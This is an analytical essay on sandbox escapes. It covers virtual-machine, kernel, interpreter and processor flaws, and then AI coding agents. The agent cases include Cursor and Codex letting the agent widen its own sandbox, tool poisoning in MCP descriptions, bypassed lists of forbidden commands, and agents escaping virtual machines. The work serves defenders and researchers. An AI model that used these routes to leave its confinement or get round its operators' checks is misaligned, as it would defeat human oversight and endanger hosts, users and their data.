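*The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014) explains how things can go wrong even with a mathematical proof that the real machine matches the intended one. Proof-carrying code is a way to run untrusted programs safely. The supplier sends a proof with the program, and the host checks the proof before running the program.

In the original scheme, the proof establishes only that certain conditions hold at certain points in the program, such as that an address is valid. Another program that performs extra operations between those points can therefore satisfy the same proof, a problem that Vanegue calls proof aliasing.

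A later and stricter scheme also tracks what each instruction leaves unchanged. Vanegue argues that even this fails if its model of memory, its simplified picture of the machine or its safety policy is incomplete. One of Vanegue's examples comes from CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with a proof of correctness. CompCert's model of memory could not represent fields of arbitrary bit length, so it could not capture a conversion between a 31-bit and a 32-bit number, which real programs perform. Similarly, a valid proof could show that the door lock's four-state design never opens without the right code, but if the model contains only those four states, the proof doesn't cover what the chip does with the other 252 values. Vanegue's short theoretical paper demonstrates no attack on a working system and leaves a complete definition of weird machines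 to later work.

The best reply is seL4, a very small kernel. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C match their specification. They explicitly assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were correct. According to the seL4 project, testers and users have found no functional defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. In that time, the project has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. It has also found some in unverified configurations, such as those for multiple processor cores and virtual machines.

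The project is reporting on its own product, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the proof prevents defects. The defects turned up where Vanegue's argument would lead us to expect them. The project has since extended its proofs to the machine code on some processors, which removes the need to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists about 340 lines of assembly for one processor family and 1,200 lines of start-up code as assumed correct. The proofs also assume that devices with direct access to memory do not misbehave. The secrecy proof assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can leak, which the project acknowledges is false because the model omits timing.

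A proof also can't correct a wrong specification. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes three questions: whether a program meets its requirement, whether the requirement matches what people wanted, and whether the model matches the world. A sound proof settles only the first. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an example in security software that AI coding agents wrote and an automatic prover checked. One encryption routine passed every proof even though it packed two bits into each number, which was right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

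A sandbox's specification includes the decision about what to trust. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that if a designer puts a trust boundary in the wrong place and writes it into the specification, a prover will confirm the mistake. A verified kernel would not stop an editor outside the sandbox from starting whatever program the agent's settings file names.

### Four reasons designers underestimate exploitable states

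The theory explains why dangerous states can exist without anyone intending them. The work above also implies four reasons why competent designers so often miss these states, and each reason leads to a prediction about real escapes. The reasons apply mainly to escapes through flaws and through trusted programs outside the sandbox. They apply less to operator mistakes, such as leaving a management service open, because the software may then be in a sane state.

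**Attackers can exploit combinations of components that designers checked only separately.** Different makers build and test each component, and nobody examines every combination, since ten components form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Bratus and colleagues argue that trustworthiness is a property of the whole system, because a secure server that reads its input through a buggy library is not secure. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Weird Machine Compositors*, describe two processing stages in automation software that were each correct alone but became exploitable when one fed the other. If this matters in practice, some escapes should occur even though every component behaves as documented, and others should combine flaws that looked minor separately. If nearly every escape came from one badly broken component, that would be evidence against this explanation.

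**Unused features stay reachable.** Kurmus, Dechand and Kapitza (2014), in *Quantifiable Run-time Kernel Attack Surface Reduction*, found that as much as 90% of the kernel's functions are unnecessary for handling a typical network service's system calls. An attacker can also call functions that the program doesn't use, which designers tend to overlook.

Li, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues (2017) found in *Lock-in-Pop* that well-used Linux kernel code contained fewer of the serious bugs they studied than its size would predict. A tool recorded which lines of the kernel ran while two students used 50 popular software packages and then worked on the same system for a week. Those lines made up 12.4% of the kernel but contained only one of 40 serious bugs, when an even spread would have put about five there. Li and colleagues then built a sandbox that let programs reach only well-used kernel code.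 Cappos, in *Lock-in-Pop Design*, reports that programs inside it could trigger 1 of 35 known kernel bugs, compared with 8 from Docker and 12 from LXC, two common container systems. Triggering a bug is easier than exploiting it, so these figures overstate the number of possible escapes from all three.

Escapes should therefore often exploit functions that the confined program never needed, as with VENOM, a flaw in the simulated floppy-disk controller of virtual machines. Such escapes should fail where operators have actually removed those functions.

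**Tests follow intended use.** A test normally checks that a permitted action works, and ordinary users rarely attempt a forbidden one, so an unwanted path can stay open unnoticed for years. Li and colleagues explain their own result by saying that many different programs constantly exercise the well-used code, which exposes its bugs. Their data can't separate this reason from the previous one, because rarely used code is also rarely tested.

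An agent under pressure to finish a task isn't limited to what testers consider normal use. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which AI systems exploited whatever their environment allowed, including bugs in a simulated world's physics that let them "surf" on boxes. We should therefore expect escapes to exploit old flaws in popular, well-tested software as well as new ones in hastily written code. Li and colleagues found substantial numbers of kernel bugs in code of every age, which gives this some support. We should also expect some agents to find a way out while trying to do something else.

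**Designers underestimate attackers' abilities or patience.** Dullien lists flaws in the Sendmail mail program, the Apache web server and memory chips that large parts of the profession considered useless to attackers until someone exploited them. Calling a flaw unexploitable means claiming that no program with a certain effect exists for a computer that nobody has programmed. People who try for a week to exploit a flaw and fail can easily mistake their failure for evidence that nobody can. Many defences also hinder an attacker only once, because the attacker can reuse a workaround against the same software.

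AI agents can carry out tedious attacks with little human effort. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working exploits within two hours. The best agent solved 157 tasks, but together the agents solved 239 across all runs, so one agent's failure was poor evidence that a flaw couldn't be exploited. If tedium no longer deters attackers, engineers will have to revise many past judgements that a flaw is impractical to exploit, and escape rates will rise with the number of attempts and the time allowed. Defences that only make an attack tedious should lose value faster than those that remove the dangerous states or stop the program as soon as it enters one.

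## Case histories: escapes from virtual machines

If the theory is right, people should keep finding exploitable flaws in old and popular software, often in functions that the confined program never needed. Virtual machines are a good test because their makers, unlike the designers of the Pokémon games, have long had to expect attacks, since cloud companies rent the machines to strangers.

When a guest's kernel starts, it looks for a disk, a display and a network card, and its drivers send each one the commands that the real device would accept. The hypervisor supplies imitations of these devices, because a guest with direct control of the host's disk could read everybody's files. When the guest sends its disk a command to fetch some data, a program on the host receives the command, finds the data in an ordinary file and passes it back.

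Every imitated device is therefore a program outside the sandbox that reads input from inside it, like the package server in the earlier example. This input is complicated because real devices have long lists of commands, some decades old, and the imitation has to handle any that a guest's driver might send.

The hypervisor's core is below the devices and divides memory and processor time among the guests. The physical processor is below the core. People have found ways to escape through each of these layers.

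### Shared folders, a display and a floppy drive

VMware Workstation runs virtual machines on a desktop computer. Its shared folders feature, which was on by default, lets a guest read and write chosen folders on the host. In October 2007 the security company Core Security told VMware that a guest could use the feature to read and write any file on the host. The public catalogue of security flaws lists the flaw as CVE-2008-0923.

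Core Security's *Path Traversal Vulnerability in VMware's Shared Folders Implementation* (2008) classes the flaw as an error in checking input. VMware's code checked that a requested file path stayed inside the shared folder, then converted the path into the form that Windows uses. Some paths passed the check but pointed outside the folder after the conversion. Commey's diagnosis of attacks on coding agents also fits this much older case, because the check approved a name that later referred to something else.

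VMware had already patched the feature once, making the conversion reject malformed text but leaving the check where it was. Gerardo Richarte of Core Security found the new flaw while writing an exploit for the old one. The new flaw exposed people who ran Workstation or two related desktop products on Windows and had shared at least one folder. It didn't affect VMware Server, which lacked the feature. VMware postponed the fix several times and released it on 18 March 2008, five months after the report and three weeks after Core Security disclosed the flaw publicly. Until then, users could protect themselves only by switching shared folders off.

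Even so, many people thought of escapes as a theoretical danger. In 2009 the Pwnie Awards compared them to unicorns, which people have read about but never seen (*The 2009 Pwnie Nominee For Best Privilege Escalation Bug*). The nominee was Cloudburst, an exploit by Kostya Kortchinsky of the security company Immunity. *CLOUDBURST* (Kortchinsky, 2009), his paper for the Black Hat security conference, examined VMware's emulated display, which accepts two- and three-dimensional drawing commands from the guest. A memory-corruption flaw in that display let a guest run code on the host.

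Immunity sold the exploit as part of Canvas, a commercial tool for testing a company's defences, according to Dark Reading's *'Cloudburst' memory-corruption exploit released with Immunity's new version of Canvas*. VMware had issued a patch in April 2009, so the exploit threatened users of Workstation, Player and related products who hadn't installed it. It is unclear how long the flaw had existed before then. Immunity's founder, Aitel (2009), announced that the exploit also got past the memory protections of Windows Vista. Those protections included a ban on running data as code, which the old game consoles lacked.

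VENOM, a flaw that Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike found in 2015, was in an imitated floppy-disk controller, a feature that fewer people want than displays or shared folders. The controller is part of QEMU, a free program that imitates computer hardware and supplies devices for two widely used hypervisors, Xen and KVM. QEMU's programmers added the controller in 2004, so the flaw went unnoticed for about 11 years.

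In CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability Details*, Geffner explains that the controller collects incoming data in a 512-byte buffer and uses a counter to track its place. Of the 32 routines that handle commands, 30 reset the counter as soon as they finish. The other two could leave it running, which allowed a guest to write past the end of the buffer. The code was safe only if all 32 routines reset the counter in time, and nobody had checked that they did. An ordinary floppy driver presumably never sent the extra data that would have exposed the mistake.

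CrowdStrike warned that the flaw might affect thousands of organisations and millions of users, according to Silicon UK's *Venom Virtualisation Vulnerability Could Impact Cloud, Data Centre Security*. VMware's products and Microsoft's Hyper-V didn't use this controller, so the flaw didn't affect them. QEMU's developers published the patch on 13 May 2015, the day CrowdStrike disclosed the flaw.

The damage would also have varied among the systems that did use it. QEMU is an ordinary program on the host, so an attacker who takes it over gets only QEMU's permissions. Ubuntu's *VENOM* (2015) explains that this version of Linux normally ran QEMU under a restricted account and inside a second sandbox. An attacker who escaped the virtual machine would still have been inside that sandbox.

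### Attacks on VMware's servers

In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, published patches for three flaws in ESXi, VMware's hypervisor for servers, and warned that attackers were already exploiting all of them. *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) rates the most severe flaw 9.3 out of 10. That flaw was in a channel that guests use to communicate with the host. The host checked a value and used it a moment later, but the value could change in between, and a guest could exploit this to run code in the host process that manages its virtual machine.

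VMware keeps that process in its own sandbox, as Ubuntu does with QEMU. The second flaw let an attacker get from the process into ESXi's kernel. The third leaked the process's memory through shared folders, the feature that Core Security had broken 17 years earlier. ESXi had all three flaws, Workstation had two, and Fusion, the version for Macs, had only the leak. Broadcom offered no workaround, so customers had to install the patches.

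The security company Huntress found an exploit kit for these flaws in December 2025 while investigating an intrusion. Huntress concludes in *The Great VM Escape* that a well-resourced developer may have built the kit more than a year before Broadcom's announcement. SecurityWeek reports that timestamps in the files point to February 2024 and that the kit supports 155 builds of ESXi. Timestamps are easy to fake, but if these are genuine, someone had a working escape from one of the most widely used server hypervisors for about a year before Broadcom announced the flaws.

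Researchers were openly attacking the same product at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays people for zero-day exploits of up-to-date software. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports that at the Berlin event in May 2025, Nguyen Hoang Thach of STAR Labs became the first contestant to exploit ESXi. The exploit won $150,000 and used a single flaw, an integer overflow, in which a number wraps round as it did in the MissingNo. glitch. Broadcom traced the flaw to one model of virtual network card and told customers that virtual machines with other models were safe.

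The next day Corentin Bayet also exploited ESXi, using two flaws, one of which an earlier contestant had already submitted. Childs also records successful attacks that day on Workstation and on another virtual machine. Thach returned in May 2026 and exploited ESXi through a memory-corruption flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026) reports a $200,000 prize, including a bonus for running code across the boundary between customers.

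The March 2025 case fits the theory's prediction that some escapes would need a combination of flaws, but each of Thach's escapes needed only one mistake in one device.

### Flaws in the hypervisor's core

Most of the 2026 cases concern KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. Its core keeps tables that translate each guest's memory addresses into locations in the host's memory. These tables confine the guest, because it can't access a location its table doesn't list.

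In July 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Januscape, a flaw in how KVM reuses these tables. When KVM needed a table, it looked for an existing one with the right address but didn't check its type, according to The Hacker News (2026). KVM's records then became inconsistent. The kernel usually detected this and shut down the host, along with every other customer's virtual machine on it. Kim released a demonstration that causes this crash but withheld an exploit said to run code on the host. Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, its maximum reward for a full escape from KVM, according to *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*. The payment supports Kim's claim that the exploit works.

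The bug had been in the kernel since August 2010, and fixing it took one added condition. KVM's developers merged the fix on 19 June and released corrected kernels on 4 July, but on 11 July *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) still listed it as pending for all seven Ubuntu releases. An escape was possible only on hosts that allowed nested virtualization, in which a guest runs virtual machines of its own. Operators who didn't need that feature could protect their hosts immediately by switching it off. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks.

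Kim had published another KVM flaw, ITScape, in June. *Арендовал виртуалку* (Antipov, 2026) describes it as two years old. A third flaw, Zapscape, followed in August. According to Fikar's *Zapscape*, it is in the same part of KVM as Januscape. In November, Oren Yomtov of Terra Security published a fourth.

| Flaw | Published | Time in the code | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape | June 2026 | 2 years | Two operations on the imitated interrupt controller could collide (Arm processors only) |
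| Januscape | July 2026 | Nearly 16 years | KVM reused a table of the wrong type |
| Zapscape | August 2026 | About 6 years | An error in KVM's software handling of memory tables |
| CVE-2026-99312 | November 2026 | Just under 4 years | KVM kept using the location of a table that the kernel had discarded (AMD processors only) |

The researchers demonstrated Yomtov's flaw from inside a rented virtual machine at the cloud company DigitalOcean, where they read about 127 GB of the host's memory. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' data. They tested writing to host memory only on their own server, where the guest changed 32 bytes of the host's kernel. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) traces the mistake to a 2022 security patch that corrected one part of a reset procedure and missed another. As with VMware's shared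 folders, people trusted repaired code that was still unsafe. The new patch resets the missed part every time, and DigitalOcean installed it without interrupting its customers. Again, hosts without nested virtualization were not affected.

Experts still disagree about the flaw's severity. The Linux kernel's security team scored it 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gave it a preliminary 5.6 and assumed that an attacker could only crash the host. That assumption is hard to reconcile with an attacker gaining access to 127 GB of somebody else's memory. The flaw resembles those on Dullien's list that professionals dismissed until someone exploited them.

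A flaw in the core is worse than one in a device in that it can bypass a sandbox around QEMU. An attacker who breaks QEMU may still be confined by that sandbox, but Januscape is entirely within the host's kernel.

An escape can also exploit a flaw in the host's kernel, outside the hypervisor. In October 2026 Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code. Vercel, a cloud company, runs customers' code in microVMs, and the host's kernel handles the network packets they send. Yibelo found that specially made packets came back with pieces of the host's memory, about 32 bytes at a time. Vercel confirmed the leak on its live service. Yibelo also used the flaw to take control of a host on test machines.

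According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), pwn.ai found no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandbox, and the virtual machine itself had no known flaw. Its designers had reduced the number of emulated devices, but the guest still needed a network, and its packets went to a kernel that contains far more code than the hypervisor. The repair checks packets at five places in the kernel code, and its author calls it partial. Yibelo directed an AI system built around OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the discovery was only partly human.

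### Leaks through the processor

A hypervisor with no bugs can still leak data if the processor it runs on has a flaw. To save time, modern processors predict what a program will do next and start the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor throws the results away, but the work leaves traces, for example in which data it moved into the processor's fastest memory. Another program can detect these traces by timing its own operations, and can sometimes work out the data behind them. Engineers call this kind of accidental leak a side channel.

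Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks published in 2018, could read memory outside a virtual machine in this way. Researchers kept finding variants after the first fixes. In September 2025 a team at ETH Zurich published VMScape, which affects several generations of AMD processors and an older generation from Intel. These processors did not fully separate the guesses they make for a guest from those they make for the program that imitates its devices. A guest could therefore steer the guesses made for that program and extract its secrets. Linux's developers then changed the kernel to clear the stored guesses before the program resumes.

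The assumption that failed here was that work the processor abandons has no effects. The seL4 project acknowledges the same gap in its secrecy proof, which leaves out timing. A side channel only lets an attacker read data, so it doesn't give control of the host unless that data includes something like a password or an encryption key. Fixing it can slow the processor down, because the processor has to discard its guesses.

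### Which flaws people find

Any count of escapes through devices, the core and the processor would partly reflect where people had looked. The three early cases above were all in imitated devices or features, and most of those from 2026 were in KVM's core. The core probably didn't get worse, but Google gave people a reason to examine it by starting a contest, kvmCTF, in 2024. Entrants reserve time on a guest running on a real host and try to break out, and Google pays only for zero-days (Google, 2024). Kim, who entered Januscape, found three of the four flaws in the table, so one person's choice of subject accounts for much of the 2026 record.

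The other cases are similar. Richarte was already studying shared folders, Geffner was reviewing hypervisors, Yibelo was taking part in a Vercel challenge, and Yomtov reported to DigitalOcean's reward programme. VMware calls its server hypervisor "a primary target" in Pwn2Own's virtualization category. A product with a long list of repaired flaws may therefore be safer than one that nobody has been paid to examine.

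Bayet and an earlier contestant both found the same flaw in ESXi, which is weak evidence about how many flaws remain. If rival teams often found the same flaws, the number of easy ones would probably be limited. But this is only one overlap among a few entries, and teams who read the same papers may search the same code.

Attackers don't enter contests, and the flaws they find become public only when someone catches them. Of the flaws described above, attackers are publicly known to have used only those from March 2025. Attacks using the others could have gone unnoticed, and no guidance exists for detecting a past attack that used Yomtov's flaw. The absence of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

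### Why people still recommend virtual machines

Escapes are no longer almost unheard of, but they still command high prices. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2025, one entrant earned $10,000, in a later round, for taking over a Red Hat Linux system from an account with limited rights. An escape from VirtualBox, Oracle's desktop hypervisor, earned $40,000, an exploit for VMware Workstation earned $80,000, and Thach's exploit for ESXi earned $150,000. The organisers' prizes reflect publicity and demand as well as difficulty, but the gap between $10,000 and $150,000 suggests that a good hypervisor is considerably harder to break than an ordinary operating system.

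A virtual machine also makes many kernel flaws much less useful to an attacker. Between 19 May and 1 July 2026, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, announced fixes or workarounds for three flaws, besides Januscape, that let a user with limited privileges take over a Linux system. An attacker in a container may be able to use such a flaw to reach the host directly, but an attacker in a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor.

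Januscape, Yomtov's flaw and the worst of the March 2025 flaws all require administrator rights inside the guest. Most intruders have to gain those rights themselves, but an operator may well give them to an agent so that it can install software.

Operators can lower the risk further by disabling features their guests don't use. Switching off nested virtualization would have stopped both Januscape and Yomtov's flaw, and switching off shared folders would have stopped CVE-2008-0923. These cases support the prediction about unused functions, but the approach is limited because few guests can do without a network. Both Thach's 2025 escape and PwnEscape went through networking code.

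Virtual machine escapes are expensive mostly because they take the time of a few very skilled people. A good part of that work is keeping track of hypotheses and failed attempts, which Yibelo's AI system did through long research sessions. By September 2026, agents themselves had escaped from virtual machines, according to InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026). People who choose virtual machines because escapes are expensive can therefore expect escapes to get cheaper.

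## Disclosed flaws in the interpreters and tools that agents use

An agent in a virtual machine may not need to attack the hypervisor, because its operator usually gives it tools that already connect to something outside the machine. Each tool's designer makes assumptions about what the agent will send it and what will happen to the result. Most of the flaws below exist because one of these assumptions was false.

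### Python, confined from within

Agents do much of their work through interpreters, which are programs that read source code and run it. Programmers have often tried to build a sandbox inside the interpreter, so that trusted and untrusted code run in the same process. This is fast and lets the two share data easily.

In 2010 a developer called Tav published a small sandbox for Python and challenged the language's core developers to break it. It was soon broken, but Victor Stinner still thought the idea had promise. He added more protections and released the result as pysandbox that June. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) describes the next three years. After three months someone escaped by altering Python's table of built-in functions, which the sandbox itself relied on. Stinner blocked the usual ways of changing such tables, but someone found another. More flaws were found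 seven months later. In 2013, participants in a security challenge found two new ones in less than a day.

Python is hard to confine from within partly because a running program can inspect itself (introspection). It can look up an object's type, the other types related to that one, and the functions that were running when an error occurred. Debuggers and testing tools need this information, but each lookup also links one object to another. If a sandbox hides the name of the function that opens files, the function still exists, because the rest of the interpreter uses it. Confined code can start from any object it holds and follow links until it reaches something it can use to escape, so the sandbox's developer has to cut every such route. One of the 2013 escapes went from an error report to the trusted part of the program in this way.

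The other 2013 flaw used Python's error messages rather than a chain of objects. When Python finds a syntax error, it displays the faulty line. Confined code could use this to read files elsewhere on the disk, because the interpreter had permission to read them even though the code didn't. Stinner took this as proof that the standard version of Python cannot contain a sandbox, since blocking the obvious ways to open a file is useless if an unrelated function reads files too. Two of the interpreter's main folders held more than 126,000 lines of C, and a single bug in them could be enough to escape.

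The repairs also made the sandbox unpleasant to use. Confined programs could no longer delete a dictionary entry in the normal way, and Stinner concluded that pysandbox was impractical for anything much harder than arithmetic. New language features can also break a sandbox. Python lost an earlier restricted mode when its developers introduced a new kind of class.

Stinner advised running the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. The archived pysandbox page tells users to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!" The core developer Coghlan (2013) replied that he trusted only operating-system mechanisms, and those only slightly. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, called it courageous to declare defeat and said that negative results need publishing (quoted in Tismer, 2013). PyPy, another implementation of Python, has a sandbox closer to what Stinner recommended. Untrusted code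 can do anything inside a separate process, but a trusted outer process controls all its input and output.

### JavaScript and the return of vm2

vm2 is a library for running untrusted JavaScript inside Node.js, the program that most developers use to run JavaScript outside a browser. It places stand-in objects, called proxies, between the confined code and the host program, and these check every interaction.

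Patrik Simek, the founder of vm2, ended the project in July 2023 after nine years. In his notice, he blamed the growing complexity of Node and mentioned "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible". The page where programmers downloaded vm2 then had a warning not to use it in production, above the old description of vm2 as a way to run untrusted code "securely".

The vm2 project came back in late 2025. In January 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a new critical escape and listed seven others from 2022 and 2023. vm2 had filtered certain functions on one version of a built-in object but not on the other. The developers fixed this, but in May GitLab's *CVE-2026-24120* (2026) recorded that attackers could get around the fix for an earlier escape.

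OffSeq's *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass in the NodeVM external-module resolver* (2026) lists another critical flaw, published in September. In one configuration, vm2 checked only the start of a module's location, so permission to load one module also allowed code to load neighbouring modules with similar names. Version 3.12.2 fixes the flaw, which is another case of a check accepting a name without establishing what it referred to, and has little to do with introspection.

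vm2's current notice is much franker than the old description. It says that JavaScript offers so many ways to get from one object to another that an airtight sandbox within the process is extremely difficult. It tells users to expect new escapes and not to rely on vm2 alone. The maintainers still consider it suitable for code from fairly trusted sources, such as a company's own plugins, but strongly recommend stronger isolation for code from strangers. An agent that reads web pages and other people's projects probably belongs with the strangers, since anyone who can influence what it reads may influence the code it writes.

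OpenAI's Codex also had a flaw in this layer. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Codex did not properly isolate the environment where it ran JavaScript. If a user had Codex process a malicious project, the project's code could run with the user's permissions. The initiative, which buys and reports flaws, reported this one to OpenAI in February and published its advisory nine weeks later.

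WebAssembly avoids much of the problem with introspection because a program in that format starts without access to the host's objects. This leaves fewer ways out of the sandbox, but safety still depends on the correctness of the compiler, a complicated program that translates WebAssembly into machine instructions. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, fixed two critical compiler flaws in October, one of which affected only ARM processors.

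### The shared folder

A coding agent needs write access to the project's folder. The designer assumes that the sandbox correctly identifies the folder's boundaries and that the agent cannot influence them.

Two products let the agent influence the limits of its own sandbox. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, let each command write to the folder in which it was running. According to Rapid7's entry on the flaw, the agent could influence the setting that named this folder, gain write access elsewhere on the machine, and use that access to get commands to run outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0. OpenAI's Codex had much the same flaw earlier. Vulners' *CVE-2025-59532 Codex has sandbox bypass due to bug in path configuration logic* explains that Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could accept a folder chosen by the model as the limit of what the model was allowed to change.

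A sandbox can also share a folder by accident. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026), a survey, describes a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that starts containers. runc left open a reference to a folder on the host, and a specially made container could use it to reach the host's files. The flaw predates most coding agents, but many of their sandboxes are built on runc. A developer who had shared only one folder would have had no reason to suspect that runc had exposed another.

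### Packages, add-ons and web pages

A package installer downloads other people's code and often runs some of it during installation, so operators try to check where packages come from. Some registries attach provenance, a signed record of how and where a package was built. *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) mentions a campaign that spread by itself through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and had valid provenance. Provenance doesn't protect users if an attacker controls the source it records. The server that supplies the packages can also put users at risk, as OpenAI's July incident showed.

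Add-on tools have a similar weakness. An MCP server gives the model a written description of each tool, which the model reads the same way it reads its user's instructions. Whoever writes the description can hide instructions in it, which researchers call tool poisoning. Rashidi's survey includes a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5% and ordinary security flaws in 7.2%. Another study tested seven well-known programs that connect to such servers, and most of them did not check the descriptions for poisoning. Agents can also load packaged skills and plugins, which often need approval only once. That approval lasts indefinitely, even if the conditions that justified it change.

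A browser agent looks at a page, decides what to do and then acts. Its designer assumes that the page doesn't change in the meantime. Researchers tested ten open-source browser agents and found that this assumption commonly fails and that attackers can exploit the gap between looking and acting. The worst of the VMware flaws from March 2025 involved the same kind of gap. An agent can check again immediately before acting, but this doesn't always work well. One set of defences for agents in general, which included monitoring for changes, lowered the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%.

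### Stored credentials

Agents often hold passwords or digital keys, including the key for paid access to the model. Before Claude Code starts work on a new project, it prompts the user to say whether they trust the project. Its designers assumed that nothing from the project could take effect until the user had answered.

Two flaws broke this assumption, according to Rashidi, who checked both in the US government's vulnerability database. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user accepted the trust dialog. The second flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious project make Claude Code send out data, including the user's Anthropic key, before the user had confirmed trust. As this flaw shows, an attacker can steal credentials without an escape in the classic sense, because the agent's own software can send them out.

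Other products have also had problems before the user enters the first prompt. Maher reports research by Datadog, a monitoring company, on how settings inside a project can influence Codex at that stage.

Credentials can also stay valid for too long. If an agent receives permission to publish a package for one step of a job, it may still have that permission ten steps later, when it is reading an untrusted web page. One design in Rashidi's survey gives the agent a separate permission for each step and withdraws it when the step ends.

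### The network filter in Vercel Sandbox

Vercel's sandbox lets customers list the servers that confined code may contact. On 12 October 2026 the security startup AIR published a way around this list. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, explains that the method exploits digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity to one another. An approved server that received a specially made certificate could send a request to a server the attacker controlled. That request could carry data out of the sandbox, even though the sandbox had contacted only an approved address.

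The filter worked only if data sent to an approved server went no further. This flaw resembles the one in Claude Cowork, where an approved address offered more functions than the designer had considered. Anthropic ran the server in that case and could change what it accepted, but Vercel's customers may approve servers that belong to other companies, which Vercel can't repair.

This may be why there was no fix when AIR published. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, said that Vercel had asked for time and didn't yet know how it would solve the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley, so the only account of its position comes from AIR, which sells AI security. Hoffman also said that the flaw appeared to be old, and that AIR had found no sign of anyone exploiting it but could not rule it out.

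The flaw lets data leak but doesn't give the agent control of the host. An operator can therefore limit the damage without waiting for Vercel by keeping secrets out of the sandbox and approving as few servers as possible.

### Programs that act on the agent's files

The seven findings that Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026 mostly concern trusted programs outside the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors handovers to such programs, so the responses from the makers of the affected software are a useful check on how serious the findings were.

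| Product | The assumption that failed | The maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Settings files in a project can't start programs without the user's approval | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Protecting Git's settings folder under its usual name is enough | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The project's copy of Python is safe for the editor to run | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Codex | A command with a harmless name is harmless whatever options come with it | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a reward for a high-severity bug |
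| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | An agent can safely contact the service that manages containers | Cursor fixed it, OpenAI called the report informational, and Google's team pointed to its documentation |
| Antigravity | The editor can safely run tasks that a project defines | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Antigravity | Blocking a list of dangerous operations on the Mac is enough | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |

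(Git is the tool that most programmers use to record versions of their code. Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line.)

The US government's National Vulnerability Database supports Pillar's account of at least two Cursor flaws. *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* confirms that the editor could run commands from a project's settings file without separate approval. *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* confirms that an agent could replace the project's copy of Python, which a trusted extension then ran outside the sandbox on Macs.

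Press coverage made the repairs sound more complete than they were. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that three vendors had patched. Only three companies make the four products, so that count would include Google, which makes Antigravity. But *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) noted in December that Pillar's posts still listed no fix for either Antigravity finding.

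The disagreement over the container service is about who is responsible. OpenAI's reply is defensible if the user gave the agent access to that service, because then the problem is a misconfiguration. But a user who only wants the agent to start a test database may not realise that the same access can expose the whole home folder, so a warning in the documentation seems a weak remedy.

One repair to Cursor was too narrow. After an earlier flaw, Cursor's maker stopped agents from writing to Git's configuration files, according to SentinelOne's entry on that flaw. Pillar then found that Git also accepts its settings folder under other names, which the new rule didn't cover. Another finding fits the theory's prediction about combinations of components. Cursor had started to accept settings files written for Claude Code, a competitor's product. Miner points out that the number of files that can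 start a program grows when products adopt one another's conventions, and that nobody is responsible for the whole list.

Lists of forbidden actions have failed in other products too. Rashidi describes a study that collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public GitHub projects, used a language model to propose ways around them, and tested those workarounds in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of workaround. Some of the lists may have been careless personal settings, but even the lowest figure makes it hard to justify relying on such a list as the main defence.

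Researchers outside Pillar have also found flaws in coding agents. In May 2026 the Pwn2Own contest added a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. The organisers accepted only exploits that crossed a security boundary during common use. They excluded tricks that merely made the model say something forbidden and attacks that needed the user to switch off permissions. Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three products, although the makers already knew about several of the flaws in Claude Code and Codex.

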